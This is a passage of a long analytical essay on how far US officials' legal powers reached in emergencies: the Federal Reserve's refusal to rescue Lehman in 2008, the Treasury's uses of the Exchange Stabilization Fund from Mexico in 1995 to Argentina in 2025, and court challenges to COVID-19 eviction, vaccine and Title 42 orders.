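Ball's critics mostly argue that Lehman's losses were far larger than he thinks. He puts its net worth, at market prices, between −$2 billion and $13 billion. *Could the Fed Have Saved Lehman?* (2016) quotes William Cline and Joseph Gagnon of the Peterson Institute, who guessed it was between −$100 billion and −$200 billion. In the worst case, the Federal Reserve would have been fully covered only if Lehman's net worth was above −$115 billion, the amount of its long-term debt. It would have been narrowly covered at −$100 billion but $85 billion short at −$200 billion. *Could the Fed Have Saved Lehman?* adds that Lehman's collateral was scattered among many affiliated companies, which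 would have made it harder to pledge quickly.

The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz replied to Ball in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*. Lehman had looked for investors all over the world and found none, so they doubt it was solvent. This ignores Barclays, which had agreed to take most of the firm. Their better argument is that a central bank shouldn't lend to an insolvent firm even against good collateral. The loan lets short-term creditors escape and leaves the losses to the long-term lenders, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think elected officials should make that choice. It also delays dealing with losses that usually grow. And if insolvent firms can borrow, healthy ones will avoid borrowing for fear of looking insolvent. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also doubt that a rescue would have done more than postpone the worst of the crisis,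 because the whole financial system was short of capital.

These are serious reasons to refuse a loan, but in 2008 they were policy reasons rather than legal ones. Congress did not bar loans to insolvent borrowers until 2010. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz say they lack the expertise to judge strict legality.

### Ball's alternative explanation

Ball thinks Paulson made the decision not to rescue Lehman, although Section 13(3) gave the Treasury Secretary no say in 2008. The rescue of Bear Stearns had drawn criticism from both parties, and the government takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on September 7 drew more. On September 9, Paulson's chief of staff wrote in an email that bailing out Lehman would be "horrible in the press". Two days later, Paulson told Bernanke and Geithner on a conference call that there would be no public money for Lehman. By several accounts,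 he added that he could not be "Mr. Bailout". Geithner was uneasy but went along. Ball suggests that Federal Reserve officials deferred to Paulson partly because they wanted the Treasury's political support for unpopular loans, and partly because he was more forceful than Bernanke.

Ball also argues that officials underestimated the damage. Bernanke has said that he never doubted the failure would be a catastrophe. But Paulson recalls in his memoir that Bernanke said on September 12 he hoped markets had had time to prepare. When the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee met on September 16, three reserve bank presidents praised the decision to let Lehman fail, and Bernanke said that the effects on the economy were difficult to assess. Alvarez later told the commission's staff he thought the shock was greater than officials had expected. The committee's transcript is the best of this evidence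 because it records what officials said at the time, while Paulson and Alvarez were recalling events later. However, the committee met the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

Brookings scholar Philip Wallach offers a more innocent explanation for Paulson's refusal. He argues that it was partly a bluff, because private firms would have offered nothing if they had expected the government to pay. Paulson says in his memoir that he would have accepted a loan like the one for Bear Stearns if it had been the only way to complete a sale. A bluff may well explain what he said on Thursday, but it doesn't explain the refusal on Sunday afternoon, when the sale had collapsed and officials had nothing left to bargain for.

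### Conti-Brown and Wallach on the statute

Wallach's argument comes from a 2015 exchange with the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown, who had called the legal explanation "pure spin". Section 13(3) required security "to the satisfaction of the Federal reserve bank", which Conti-Brown read as letting the bank itself decide what was enough. On that reading, the law left the decision to officials and so could not have prevented them from acting. *Did The Fed Fail To Save Lehman Brothers Because It Legally Couldn't?* (2015), a post on the law blog The Conglomerate, took Conti-Brown's side.

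Wallach, in *Lehman the Lemon, or Lehman the Forsaken?*, replied that this reading leaves the statute with no limits, because the Federal Reserve could lend to a firm it knew would never repay and so spend public money without a vote in Congress. He and most observers take the clause to mean that the Federal Reserve must believe the collateral is sound. He concedes that this is a judgment call that no court was likely to review, and that officials obscured matters by blaming their decision on clear legal limits. But he thinks the law still shaped which options they took seriously. In his view, they saw that a loan to Lehman would stretch their powers further than the public would accept as legitimate and decided against it, which made the decision both legal and political.

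In *Wallach vs. Conti-Brown on the Fed and Lehman*, Conti-Brown accepted that law was present throughout the crisis in a way that plain politics was not, but he still called the legal claim a "post-hoc invention". He objected to the justification the officials gave, though he said that, given the political pressure, he might have done exactly what they did.

I think Wallach has the better reading of the statute, but it doesn't justify the officials' account. If the test is what they genuinely believed about the collateral, somebody had to form a belief about it, and the record contains only a general impression that Lehman was in deep financial trouble. Ball's argument also doesn't depend on Conti-Brown's reading. He accepts that the Federal Reserve had to expect repayment and argues that it could have.

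CEPR's *If the Fed had Bailed Out Lehman, Who Would Have Stopped Them?* (2014) makes a cruder objection, that the legal excuse is absurd because no one would have had standing to sue over a rescue. The point about standing is probably right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because officials often obey laws that no court will enforce, as federal agencies do with the Antideficiency Act. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* goes further and argues that a central bank is supposed to break its limits in an emergency. The Bank of England repeatedly exceeded its 1844 charter during panics, and the government chose not to punish it. Bernanke rejected that idea when he told the commission that he would not break the law.

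### How a real legal limit would have looked

Officials who want to act and run into a legal limit usually go as far as the limit allows, but the Federal Reserve stopped well short of it. Lehman's London brokerage needed cash on Monday morning, and the parent company had guaranteed its debts, so a default in London would bring down the parent. The Federal Reserve refused to lend to the London firm. It also let the New York brokerage pledge only assets that had been on its own books on Friday, which prevented the group from pooling its collateral. Baxter said that moving assets between the companies might have violated bankruptcy law. That concern makes sense if officials already expected the parent to fail, but it does not explain why they let it fail. The evidence from Ball that is hardest to reconcile with the officials' account is that a week later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend to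 the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

Officials also did not mention the law at first, though one would expect them to if it was the reason. When Bernanke first explained the decision to Congress, on September 23, he said the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to protect themselves. He did not mention collateral or legal authority until October 7. Bernanke later wrote that he and Paulson had agreed to be vague because admitting they were powerless could have set off runs on other firms. The dates fit that explanation, since the admission became less dangerous after October 3, when Congress gave the Treasury power to put capital into banks. But they fit equally well with officials looking for a better justification once the damage was obvious.

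The Federal Reserve's lawyers read the collateral rule generously when they wanted to lend. In October 2008, Alvarez's office wrote a memo to justify a new program that bought short-term company debt. The lawyers wrote that a reserve bank had "extremely broad" discretion over security and could even accept collateral worth less than the loan. They added that collateral had traditionally been enough to secure repayment, so the memo did not approve loans that the Federal Reserve expected to lose money on. But a standard that loose would have left plenty of room to lend to Lehman if officials had wanted to. Wallach concedes in *When We Fought the Law, and the Law…Went Quietly* that Lehman was unusual and that the law repeatedly failed to stop officials later in the crisis.

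Evidence that officials asked Congress early for more power would help their case. Michele Davis, a senior Treasury official at the time, told PBS Frontline's *From Bear to Lehman* that regulators knew Lehman was in danger and lacked the authority to step in, but that it was a difficult time to ask Congress for more. If she is right, the officials did lack the authority, partly because of politics.

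The law ruled out a capital injection and an unlimited guarantee, either of which might have saved Lehman. It did not clearly rule out a secured loan, and no surviving document shows anyone rejecting one on legal grounds. We can only guess whether Lehman would have repaid a loan and what officials privately believed about its collateral. I think the legal gaps left officials with only the option of a loan, which they disliked for political and practical reasons and dropped before anyone had seriously asked whether it was legal.

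## The Exchange Stabilization Fund: from Mexico in 1995 to money market funds in 2008

Lehman's bankruptcy set off a run on money market funds, which many Americans and companies used much like bank accounts. Four days later the Treasury promised to cover the funds' losses, although no statute mentioned such a guarantee. It backed the promise with the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), which Congress created in 1934 to steady the dollar. President Bill Clinton had used the ESF in 1995 to lend to Mexico while Congress was still arguing over whether to help.

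### A fund with few conditions

In the early 1930s Britain ran a fund that traded currencies to influence exchange rates, and Congress feared that such funds would take export markets away from American firms. *Adventures in the Zone of Twilight*, Covey's 1996 article in the Yale Law Journal, quotes a House committee that wanted an American fund to defend the dollar against them. The Gold Reserve Act of 1934 created the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF). Its money came from the profit the government made on its gold by raising the official price from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020). Most of the original $2 billion went to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, when the United States joined it in 1945. But the ESF keeps its earnings, and by March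 1995 it had grown to about $37.5 billion. The Treasury therefore has money available in a crisis without waiting for an appropriation.

Section 5302 of title 31 of the U.S. Code allows the Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval, to use the fund to "deal in gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities" that the Secretary "considers necessary". These dealings must be consistent with American obligations in the IMF on "orderly exchange arrangements and a stable system of exchange rates". A loan to a foreign government may run for more than six months in any twelve-month period only if the President tells Congress in writing that unique or emergency circumstances require it.

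Before 1976 the statute reserved the fund for "stabilizing the exchange value of the dollar". By then the dollar floated and had no fixed value to defend, so Congress replaced those words with the reference to the IMF. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026) treats the change as an expansion that left the Secretary with "almost unlimited authority". Covey thinks Congress was only updating the wording. How far the authority extends depends largely on the phrase "consistent with". If it means that a transaction must help to keep exchange rates orderly, the fund still has a purpose that limits its use. If it means only that a transaction must not breach IMF obligations, the Treasury can use the fund for nearly anything that takes the form of a credit or a security.

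Nobody is well placed to settle the question. The statute makes the Secretary's decisions "final" and bars other government officers and employees from reviewing them. It does not mention courts, but hardly anyone would have standing to challenge a loan to a foreign government. Congress gets a monthly statement of the fund's agreements and transactions, usually after the Treasury has acted.

### Mexico, 1995

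By January 1995 the peso had lost much of its value and Mexico was running out of the dollars it needed to repay its bonds. On January 12 Clinton asked Congress for $40 billion in loan guarantees, and many members objected. On January 31, with no bill passed, Clinton announced that the ESF would provide up to $20 billion instead. The IMF pledged another $17.8 billion. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin put the usable part of the ESF at $29.5 billion, so the plan committed about two-thirds of that amount to Mexico.

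The leaders of both parties in Congress backed the switch. In *Statement With Congressional Leaders on Financial Assistance to Mexico* (Clinton, 1995), they and Clinton agreed that the President had "full authority" to use the fund. The five leaders' support protected Clinton politically, but it did not have the force of law, and the plan they endorsed avoided a vote in Congress.

The Treasury signed the agreements with Mexico on February 21. Its lawyers had oral approval from the Justice Department by then, and the written opinion followed on March 2. The Justice Department's *Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund to Provide Loans and Credits* (1995) covers three kinds of support: 90-day currency swaps, swaps of up to five years, and guarantees of Mexican government debt for up to ten. The argument has three steps:

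1. In a swap, Mexico borrows dollars and hands over pesos, so a swap is a loan. A guarantee works like a line of credit. Both count as dealing in instruments of credit.
2. Steadying the peso and preventing disorder in currency markets fits the obligations of an IMF member. In any case, the statute leaves that judgment to the Secretary.
3. The statute expressly allows credits longer than six months in an emergency. A Senate committee had given political assassinations and unforeseen economic developments as examples in 1976, and Mexico had recently suffered both.

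The Justice Department conceded in its opinion that no earlier ESF credit came close to these in size and length. The nearest precedent was President Ronald Reagan's 1982 loan to Mexico, for up to a year. In 1989 the Treasury had considered an ESF loan to Poland but decided to ask Congress for the money instead, because a loan without an IMF program or a sure source of repayment looked too much like foreign aid. The Justice Department argued that Mexico's case was different because the IMF was lending alongside the United States and Mexico had pledged income from its oil exports for repayment.

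Covey argues that the Mexican loans were foreign aid. The Treasury lent dollars so that Mexico could pay its bondholders, rather than buying pesos to support their price. The $20 billion it offered was more than the entire foreign aid budget of $12.1 billion for 1996. Covey concludes that Clinton had no power to commit the money until Congress appropriated it.

This account explains the purpose of the loans well, but it requires more than the statute does. When a government defaults, its currency usually falls further, so paying the bondholders did help the peso. The Justice Department has the stronger argument on the text. Its weakest point is the claim that the Secretary alone decides whether a loan fits the IMF rules. If that is right, no one else can hold the Secretary to the one condition on the fund's purpose.

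Congress responded by setting conditions on the loans instead of prohibiting them. An act of April 10, 1995 required monthly reports from the Treasury. It also barred further lending to Mexico unless the President certified that the loans had adequate backing and no projected cost, and that the House had received the documents it had requested. Clinton gave the certification, and the lending continued. In July the House voted to cut off further money. By then Congress had come close to ratifying the program by passing a law on how the loans could continue. Mexico borrowed $12 billion from the fund and repaid it by January 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Exchange Stabilization Fund of the U.S. Treasury Department*.

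### The run of September 2008

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. It keeps the price of a share at $1, so investors come to think of their shares as money in the bank, but the government does not insure them. One large fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt. On September 16 it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents.

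Investors then pulled out of other funds, including ones that held safer assets. The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study of the guarantee, puts withdrawals between September 10 and October 1 at $439 billion, about an eighth of a $3.5 trillion market. The Congressional Research Service estimates $250 billion. The funds had to sell assets at falling prices to raise cash, and companies that borrowed from them to cover everyday costs could no longer depend on them for credit.

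Paulson sought President George W. Bush's approval for the Treasury's response in a memorandum on September 18. The next day, Bush approved a guarantee of up to $50 billion in *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (Bush, 2008), and the Treasury announced it. The guarantee would protect the $1 share price of funds that paid a fee, which was between 1 cent and 1.5 cents per $100 insured for the first three months.

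The ESF held $50 billion in total, and at its peak the program covered $3.2 trillion, so the Treasury had about 1.5 cents behind each dollar it guaranteed. If every fund had lost 3 cents on the dollar, as the Reserve Primary Fund had, the bill would have been about $96 billion, nearly twice what the ESF held. Officials did not expect losses that large. Many funds held mostly government debt, and the Treasury thought healthy funds were in trouble only because their investors were all leaving at once. It expected a believable guarantee to stop the withdrawals and so cost little. The government forecast losses of $2.5 billion.

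The terms reduced the risk further. A fund whose shares had already fallen below 99.5 cents on September 19 could not join. A fund that made a claim had to close and sell its assets, so its parent company had a strong reason to cover a loss itself. The guarantee covered only money already in the funds on September 19, because officials feared that depositors would otherwise move their savings out of banks. This limit probably also made a legal challenge less likely, because a bank that had lost deposits to a guaranteed fund would have been the plaintiff most likely to have standing.

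### Did a domestic guarantee serve exchange-rate stability?

The U.S. Treasury linked the run to exchange rates in its September 19 press release, *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds*. It said that worries about the funds had strained markets around the world, which had made exchange markets much more volatile. Alvarez and colleagues say that forced sales by the funds would have weakened the American economy and so lowered the value of the dollar, and that the runs threatened to spread the stress abroad.

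Each step in this argument is plausible, but the same argument would connect the dollar to almost any large American business. It would have justified buying shares in Lehman on September 14, when officials were saying that no agency had the power to put capital into a failing firm. The theory did not fit events especially well either. The dollar rose against most major currencies that autumn because frightened investors abroad wanted dollar assets, though officials could not have counted on this when they announced the guarantee.

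The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the bailout, examined the program's legal basis a year later. Its *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009) found it "not immediately apparent" that the 1934 act allowed the program. The Treasury seemed never to have used the fund for domestic borrowers or investors before, or to run an insurance scheme. The panel quoted a 1976 Senate committee report, which described the fund's main use as short-term credit to foreign countries to counter instability in exchange markets. That description covers at least part of the support for Mexico, but not a guarantee for American savers. The panel also complained that the Treasury had given no legal analysis to defend the program.

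The guarantee's purpose was harder to reconcile with the statute than its form. The Treasury's press release describes the 1934 act as authorizing deals consistent with IMF obligations "to promote international financial stability", but the statute refers to exchange arrangements and exchange rates, which is a narrower subject. The Treasury framed the guarantee as an agreement to buy assets from the funds at a set price, and the statute plainly allows buying securities. The Justice Department had also accepted guarantees as a kind of credit in 1995.

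The program took a form the statute allows, but it didn't deal with exchange rates, which are the statute's subject. It was lawful if "consistent with" means "not in conflict with", since nothing in the IMF's rules forbids a member to protect its own savers, but very hard to defend if the phrase requires a real connection to exchange rates. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* claims that the Treasury's top lawyer "could barely keep a straight face" when recalling the justification in 2011. That is one writer's impression of a video, and Alvarez and colleagues defended the program in earnest in 2018. Still, the legal theory was clearly improvised, and weaker than the one the Federal Reserve had used for its loans to Bear Stearns and AIG.

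### The slower route through Congress

Meanwhile, on the evening of September 18, Paulson and Ben Bernanke told congressional leaders that they needed a new law. On September 20, the Treasury sent Congress a draft of about three pages that asked for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The draft would have barred any court or agency from reviewing the Secretary's decisions, a broader restriction than even the ESF statute contained. Congress removed that clause and added oversight bodies and limits on executives' pay.

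| Date (2008) | Money market guarantee | Bailout law |
|---|---|---|
| September 18 | Paulson sends the proposal to Bush | Paulson and Bernanke meet congressional leaders |
| September 19 | Bush approves it and the Treasury announces it | |
| September 20 | | The Treasury sends Congress a draft |
| September 29 | The program opens | The House rejects the bill, 228 to 205 |
| October 1 | | The Senate passes a longer version, 74 to 25 |
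| October 3 | The new law promises to repay any ESF losses | The House passes it, 263 to 171, and Bush signs it |

Congress took 13 days from draft to signature, which is extremely fast for a law of that size but was too slow for a run in which investors could withdraw their money the same day. The House's rejection on September 29 sent stock prices down steeply, but by then investors in money market funds had held a federal promise for ten days. Bush's *Memorandum on Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2008) replaced the first approval the same day. It dropped the $50 billion figure and referred instead to terms in a new memorandum from Paulson.

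The guarantee's effect in those two weeks is uncertain. The Oversight Panel credited it with helping to stop the run, but on the same day as the guarantee, the Federal Reserve announced a program to finance purchases of the funds' assets, and scholars disagree about how much each helped. The guarantee did nothing for banks, and Washington Mutual failed on September 25 while Congress was still negotiating.

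The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which officials had presented as a way to buy mortgage-related assets. Its definition of a troubled asset also included any other financial instrument that the Secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought necessary to buy for financial stability. The Treasury soon relied on that definition to buy shares in banks. The program drew fierce criticism, but Alvarez and colleagues say its legal basis was never in doubt, and they are right that the broad wording left little room for dispute. After two weeks in Congress, officials had a much larger and legally safer power than the one they had improvised overnight.

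### A ban, and a suspension in 2020

The guarantee ended on September 18, 2009, after two extensions. No fund made a claim, and the Treasury collected $1.2 billion in fees. This result has little bearing on whether the program was legal, but it meant that nobody had a loss to complain about.

By then, Congress had already addressed the guarantee in the bailout law. One section, printed in the U.S. Code as *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*, requires the Treasury Secretary to repay the ESF from bailout money for any losses on the guarantee and prohibits the Secretary from using the ESF for any future guarantee of money market funds. Congress thus accepted the program while it was running but prevented it from serving as a precedent for another.

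The ban covers only one industry, and Congress did not change the broad language that the Treasury had relied on. Alvarez and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they complain that the ban, together with the end of TARP in 2010, left the Treasury with no emergency tools for a future crisis. In March 2020 the Treasury pledged ESF money to cover possible losses on several Federal Reserve lending programs, in some cases before Congress had voted any money for them. Like the guarantee, these were domestic uses, and their connection to exchange-rate policy was no clearer.

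Congress lifted the ban on March 27, 2020, in its main pandemic relief law, but only until December 31. Any new guarantee had to end by that date and could cover no more than an investor had held the day before the guarantee was announced. If claims exceeded the fees, the law provided money to make up the difference. Much of this copied the program the Treasury had improvised in 2008. The law gave the Treasury a standby power with written conditions for nine months, which it never used.

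### Argentina, 2025

On October 9, 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank. The ESF would buy pesos with dollars, which would help President Javier Milei's government support the peso before legislative elections on October 26. The fund had about $35 billion in liquid assets at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025). Argentina drew $2.5 billion in October and repaid it in December. The swap line was still open in February 2026.

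President Donald Trump appeared to make the support depend on Milei's party doing well in the election. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) asked the Treasury on October 16 which statute it was relying on, and four days later they questioned the legality of the whole operation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had chaired the Oversight Panel in 2009, made a more careful argument. She conceded that the 1934 act gives the Treasury "extraordinary powers" to intervene in currency markets and extend credit, but argued that Congress meant them to serve the national interest and that rescuing Argentina's markets did not.

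Her concession was sensible. Buying pesos is literally dealing in foreign exchange, and the purpose was to steady an exchange rate. Under the statute's text, the Argentine swap is much easier to defend than the 2008 guarantee and somewhat easier than the Mexican loans. The objections that the swap helped a political ally and that Argentina matters little to the American economy are about whether the Secretary used the power well, which the statute leaves to the Secretary and the President.

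The critics have a better legal case on disclosure. The statute requires that two congressional committees receive a detailed monthly statement showing every agreement made or renewed. The Treasury did not publish the swap's terms or length. In a letter posted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, senators cite a press report that the Treasury had classified the agreement, and they argue that the Gold Reserve Act obliges the Treasury to give their committees the details. Classification may justify keeping an agreement from the public, but it does not obviously justify withholding the agreement from the committees named in the statute.

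The six-month rule should apply to the agreement with Argentina, because the Justice Department treated swaps as loans in 1995. The $2.5 billion was outstanding for about two months, well within the limit. It is less clear whether the rule also covers an unused line of credit. If it does, keeping the line open past April 2026 would require Trump to send Congress a written statement. Members of Congress introduced bills to block the support or redirect the money to domestic uses.

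## COVID-19 in the United States: old public-health laws put to new uses

Few people could have sued over the Treasury's uses of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, because its loans and guarantees harmed almost no one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials issued emergency orders that barred landlords from evicting tenants, required employers to check vaccinations and closed shops, and the people these orders harmed had standing to sue. Judges therefore tested the kinds of legal theories that only government lawyers had examined in 2008, and they rejected several.

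### Who holds public-health power

State governments have a general power to govern, including to protect public health, without needing a grant from the federal Constitution. In 1905 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that let local health boards require smallpox vaccination and fined adults who refused. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and a federal agency such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can issue orders in an epidemic only if a statute allows it.

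The CDC based its most contested pandemic orders on the Public Health Service Act of 1944. Section 361 deals with diseases that arrive from abroad or spread between states. Section 362 lets officials suspend the entry of people and goods from a country where a disease is spreading. Officials had rarely used either section. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), they had mostly used section 361 to quarantine infected people and to ban animals that carry disease, such as small turtles in 1975.

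### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from homes with federal assistance or federally backed loans. The ban expired in July, and Congress did not renew it. On August 8 President Donald Trump told health officials to consider whether a halt to evictions was necessary to stop the virus from crossing state lines. The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) took effect on September 4. It covered tenants throughout the country who declared financial need. Landlords who violated it risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

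Section 361 authorizes regulations that officials judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from one state to another. The second sentence lists ways to carry out these regulations, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". The government argued that the first sentence gave the CDC broad power and that an eviction ban was a necessary measure.

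The health argument was that people who lose their homes often move in with relatives or go to shelters, where a respiratory virus spreads easily, and that some move to another state. The CDC cited models in which eviction raised the risk of infection by up to 30 percent for some evicted people and those they moved in with. It also cited studies linking more than 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the end of state eviction bans. These figures support the claim that evictions spread the disease, but they are much less informative about how many infected tenants crossed a state line. That movement between states was the part of the argument that brought evictions within a federal power.

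Congress extended the order once, to the end of January 2021. The CDC, by then under President Joe Biden, extended it three more times, to July 31. On May 5 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., sided with a group of landlords and realtors and ruled that the CDC had no power to issue the order, but she suspended her ruling while the government appealed. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the suspension, and on June 29 it refused by five votes to four.

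Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, agreed with the landlords that the CDC had exceeded its authority. But he voted to leave the ban in place because it had only a few weeks left to run, and that time would let officials distribute more of the rent assistance that Congress had funded. He wrote that the CDC would need "clear and specific congressional authorization" to extend the ban past July 31.

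The White House treated this as a ruling of the whole Court. Two days before the ban expired, the press secretary asked Congress to extend it, saying that the justices had ruled out an extension by the CDC. Congress did not act. On August 2 a senior White House official said that the CDC had been "unable to find legal authority" to extend the ban. Meanwhile, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who lacked the votes for a new law, told the administration to "get better lawyers", and the White House consulted several law professors.

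On August 3 the CDC issued a new eviction ban limited to counties with substantial or high transmission, which then covered about 80 percent of counties and 90 percent of the population. Shortly before the announcement, a reporter asked Biden whether such an order would survive in the Supreme Court. He answered that most scholars thought it was "not likely to pass constitutional muster", though several key scholars thought it might (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Fighting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2021). At a minimum, he said, the litigation would "probably give some additional time" to pay out $45 billion in rent assistance. Biden expected to lose in court, and he justified the order as a way to deliver housing aid even though its legal authority came from a disease statute.

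Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department office that advises presidents on the law, thinks Biden understated the legal case for renewing the eviction ban. Goldsmith (2021), in *The Anatomy of a Screw Up*, points out that the Supreme Court's June order only left the existing ban in place. Kavanaugh was the only justice who said the CDC lacked authority, and he was writing about a nationwide ban. The four justices who voted to end the ban gave no reasons. An appeals court had also thought the government was likely to win. Goldsmith concludes that the administration could lawfully have renewed the ban at any time, but he saw good reasons for caution, above all that a quick defeat might limit what the CDC could do in a later emergency.

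If Goldsmith is right, officials spent several days describing a legal risk as a legal prohibition. Their reversal is unusually direct evidence of how flexible a claim of missing authority can be, because political pressure grew between August 2 and August 3 but the statute did not change.

On August 26 the Supreme Court ended the ban by six votes to three. The unsigned majority opinion interpreted the first sentence of section 361 by looking at the measures listed in the second. Fumigating a building or destroying an infected animal attacks the disease itself, whereas an eviction ban affects its spread between states only if some tenants, once evicted, would cross a state line while infected. The majority also asked whether the government's reading would let the CDC order free grocery deliveries to the sick, or free computers so that people could work from home. The government had identified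 no limit except the CDC's own judgment of what was necessary.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting for the Court's three liberals, argued that eviction bans were a known health measure when Congress wrote section 361. In 1920, New York City's health department had forbidden landlords to remove tenants sick with influenza without its permission. He also cited someone who helped draft the section and had told Congress that its second sentence was there to authorize inspections and similar steps. Breyer added that section 361 plainly allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than an eviction ban restricts landlords, and that Congress had extended the CDC's order by name.

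Breyer's evidence shows that the CDC's reading was reasonable, but he did not supply the limit the majority had asked for. The Treasury's argument for its 2008 money market guarantee had the same weakness, since it could have justified almost any rescue. In the CDC's case, though, the landlords could take their objection to court.

Congress passed no new ban. In the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Eviction Moratorium*, the administration instead asked states, cities, local courts and landlords to prevent evictions.

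### The vaccine-or-test rule for large employers

Two weeks after that defeat, on September 9, 2021, Biden announced that large employers would have to ensure that their workers were vaccinated or tested weekly. No federal agency had a general power to require vaccination, so the administration turned to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety under a 1970 statute.

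OSHA normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it makes a rule. The statute allows it to skip these steps and issue an "emergency temporary standard", which lasts six months. Workers must face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents or from "new hazards", and the standard must be necessary to protect them. OSHA had used this power nine times before the pandemic. Opponents had challenged six of those standards in court, and only one of the six had survived in full.

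The rule came out on November 5 and covered 84 million workers, at almost every employer with 100 or more staff. Unvaccinated workers had to wear a mask and take a weekly test, at their own expense unless the employer paid. Employers could also drop the testing option and require vaccination. OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalizations in six months.

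An appeals court in New Orleans suspended the rule almost at once, and another in Cincinnati restored it in December. The rule took effect in the week of January 10, 2022, according to KFF Health News' *Justices Block Broad Worker Vaccine Requirement, Allow Health Worker Mandate to Proceed*. The Supreme Court blocked it on January 13, again by six votes to three, and OSHA withdrew it two weeks later.

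The Supreme Court's decision in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) depended on the meaning of "occupational". The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, and that COVID-19 was a danger of daily life that people also faced at home, at school and at sports events. A vaccination, unlike a hard hat, "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". The majority said OSHA could still regulate jobs that carried a special risk, such as those in laboratories that study the virus or in very crowded workplaces, but the rule before the Court treated most lifeguards the same way as medics and meatpackers.

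The three dissenters replied that the statute does not require a hazard to be unique to work. OSHA has long had rules on fire, faulty wiring and unsafe drinking water, which also threaten people elsewhere. A virus is a harmful agent, this one was new, and workers have little control over how close they stand to colleagues. This reading of the text is hard to answer, and the majority made little attempt to do so. It relied instead on the rule's size and on OSHA's having issued nothing like it in half a century.

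OSHA had also weakened its own case by telling a federal court, less than two years earlier, that the statute did "not authorize OSHA to issue sweeping health standards" affecting workers' lives outside work. Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted that statement against the agency in a concurring opinion. If an agency justifies inaction by saying it lacks a power, it may find it difficult to claim that power later.

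### Why the health-worker mandate survived

On the same day the Court allowed a stricter rule to go ahead. The Department of Health and Human Services had required hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities to have their staff vaccinated if they wanted payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for elderly, disabled and poor people. The rule covered about 10 million workers. It allowed medical and religious exemptions but offered no testing option. Two district courts had blocked it in November, and the justices lifted those orders by five votes to four. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

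The statute made the difference, because Congress had allowed the department to set conditions for hospitals that it finds necessary "in the interest of the health and safety" of patients, and had given it similar powers over most other kinds of facility. Preventing staff from infecting frail patients is clearly a matter of patient safety. The Supreme Court majority in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) also stressed that the department had used these powers for years to require infection-control programs, and that health workers commonly need vaccinations against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles. Missouri, which was challenging the rule, conceded that the department could make hospital staff wear gloves and wash their hands in a set way, so it could object only that requiring a vaccine went too far.

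It also helped that the rule was a condition on government funding, whereas OSHA was giving orders to private businesses, most of which received no such funding.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the department had assembled its authority from scattered clauses, and that the statutes for five of the fifteen kinds of facility did not mention health and safety. The majority answered that those five employed less than 3 percent of the workers. Thomas was right that Congress had never specifically approved a vaccine mandate for health workers. But the department had a general power that fitted the purpose and a long record of using it that way, which neither the CDC nor OSHA could show. The department kept the mandate until mid-2023.

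### Title 42: from disease control to border policy

The longest-lasting of these measures rested on section 362, which became known as "Title 42" after the part of the U.S. Code that contains it. When a disease in another country creates a serious danger, and arrivals from that country increase that danger, officials may suspend "the right to introduce such persons and property". Congress first enacted this power in 1893. President Herbert Hoover used it in 1929 to restrict travel from certain countries during a meningitis outbreak (Congressional Research Service, 2022). *The Afterlife of Title 42* (2025), a legal study, finds that no one had used the 1944 version before 2020.

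On March 20, 2020, the CDC issued an order under section 362 against people who arrived from Mexico or Canada without valid travel documents. Border agents could expel them at once, usually without letting them ask for asylum, although immigration law lets people who reach American soil apply for it. The order exempted citizens, permanent residents and travelers with valid papers, even though they could carry the virus just as easily.

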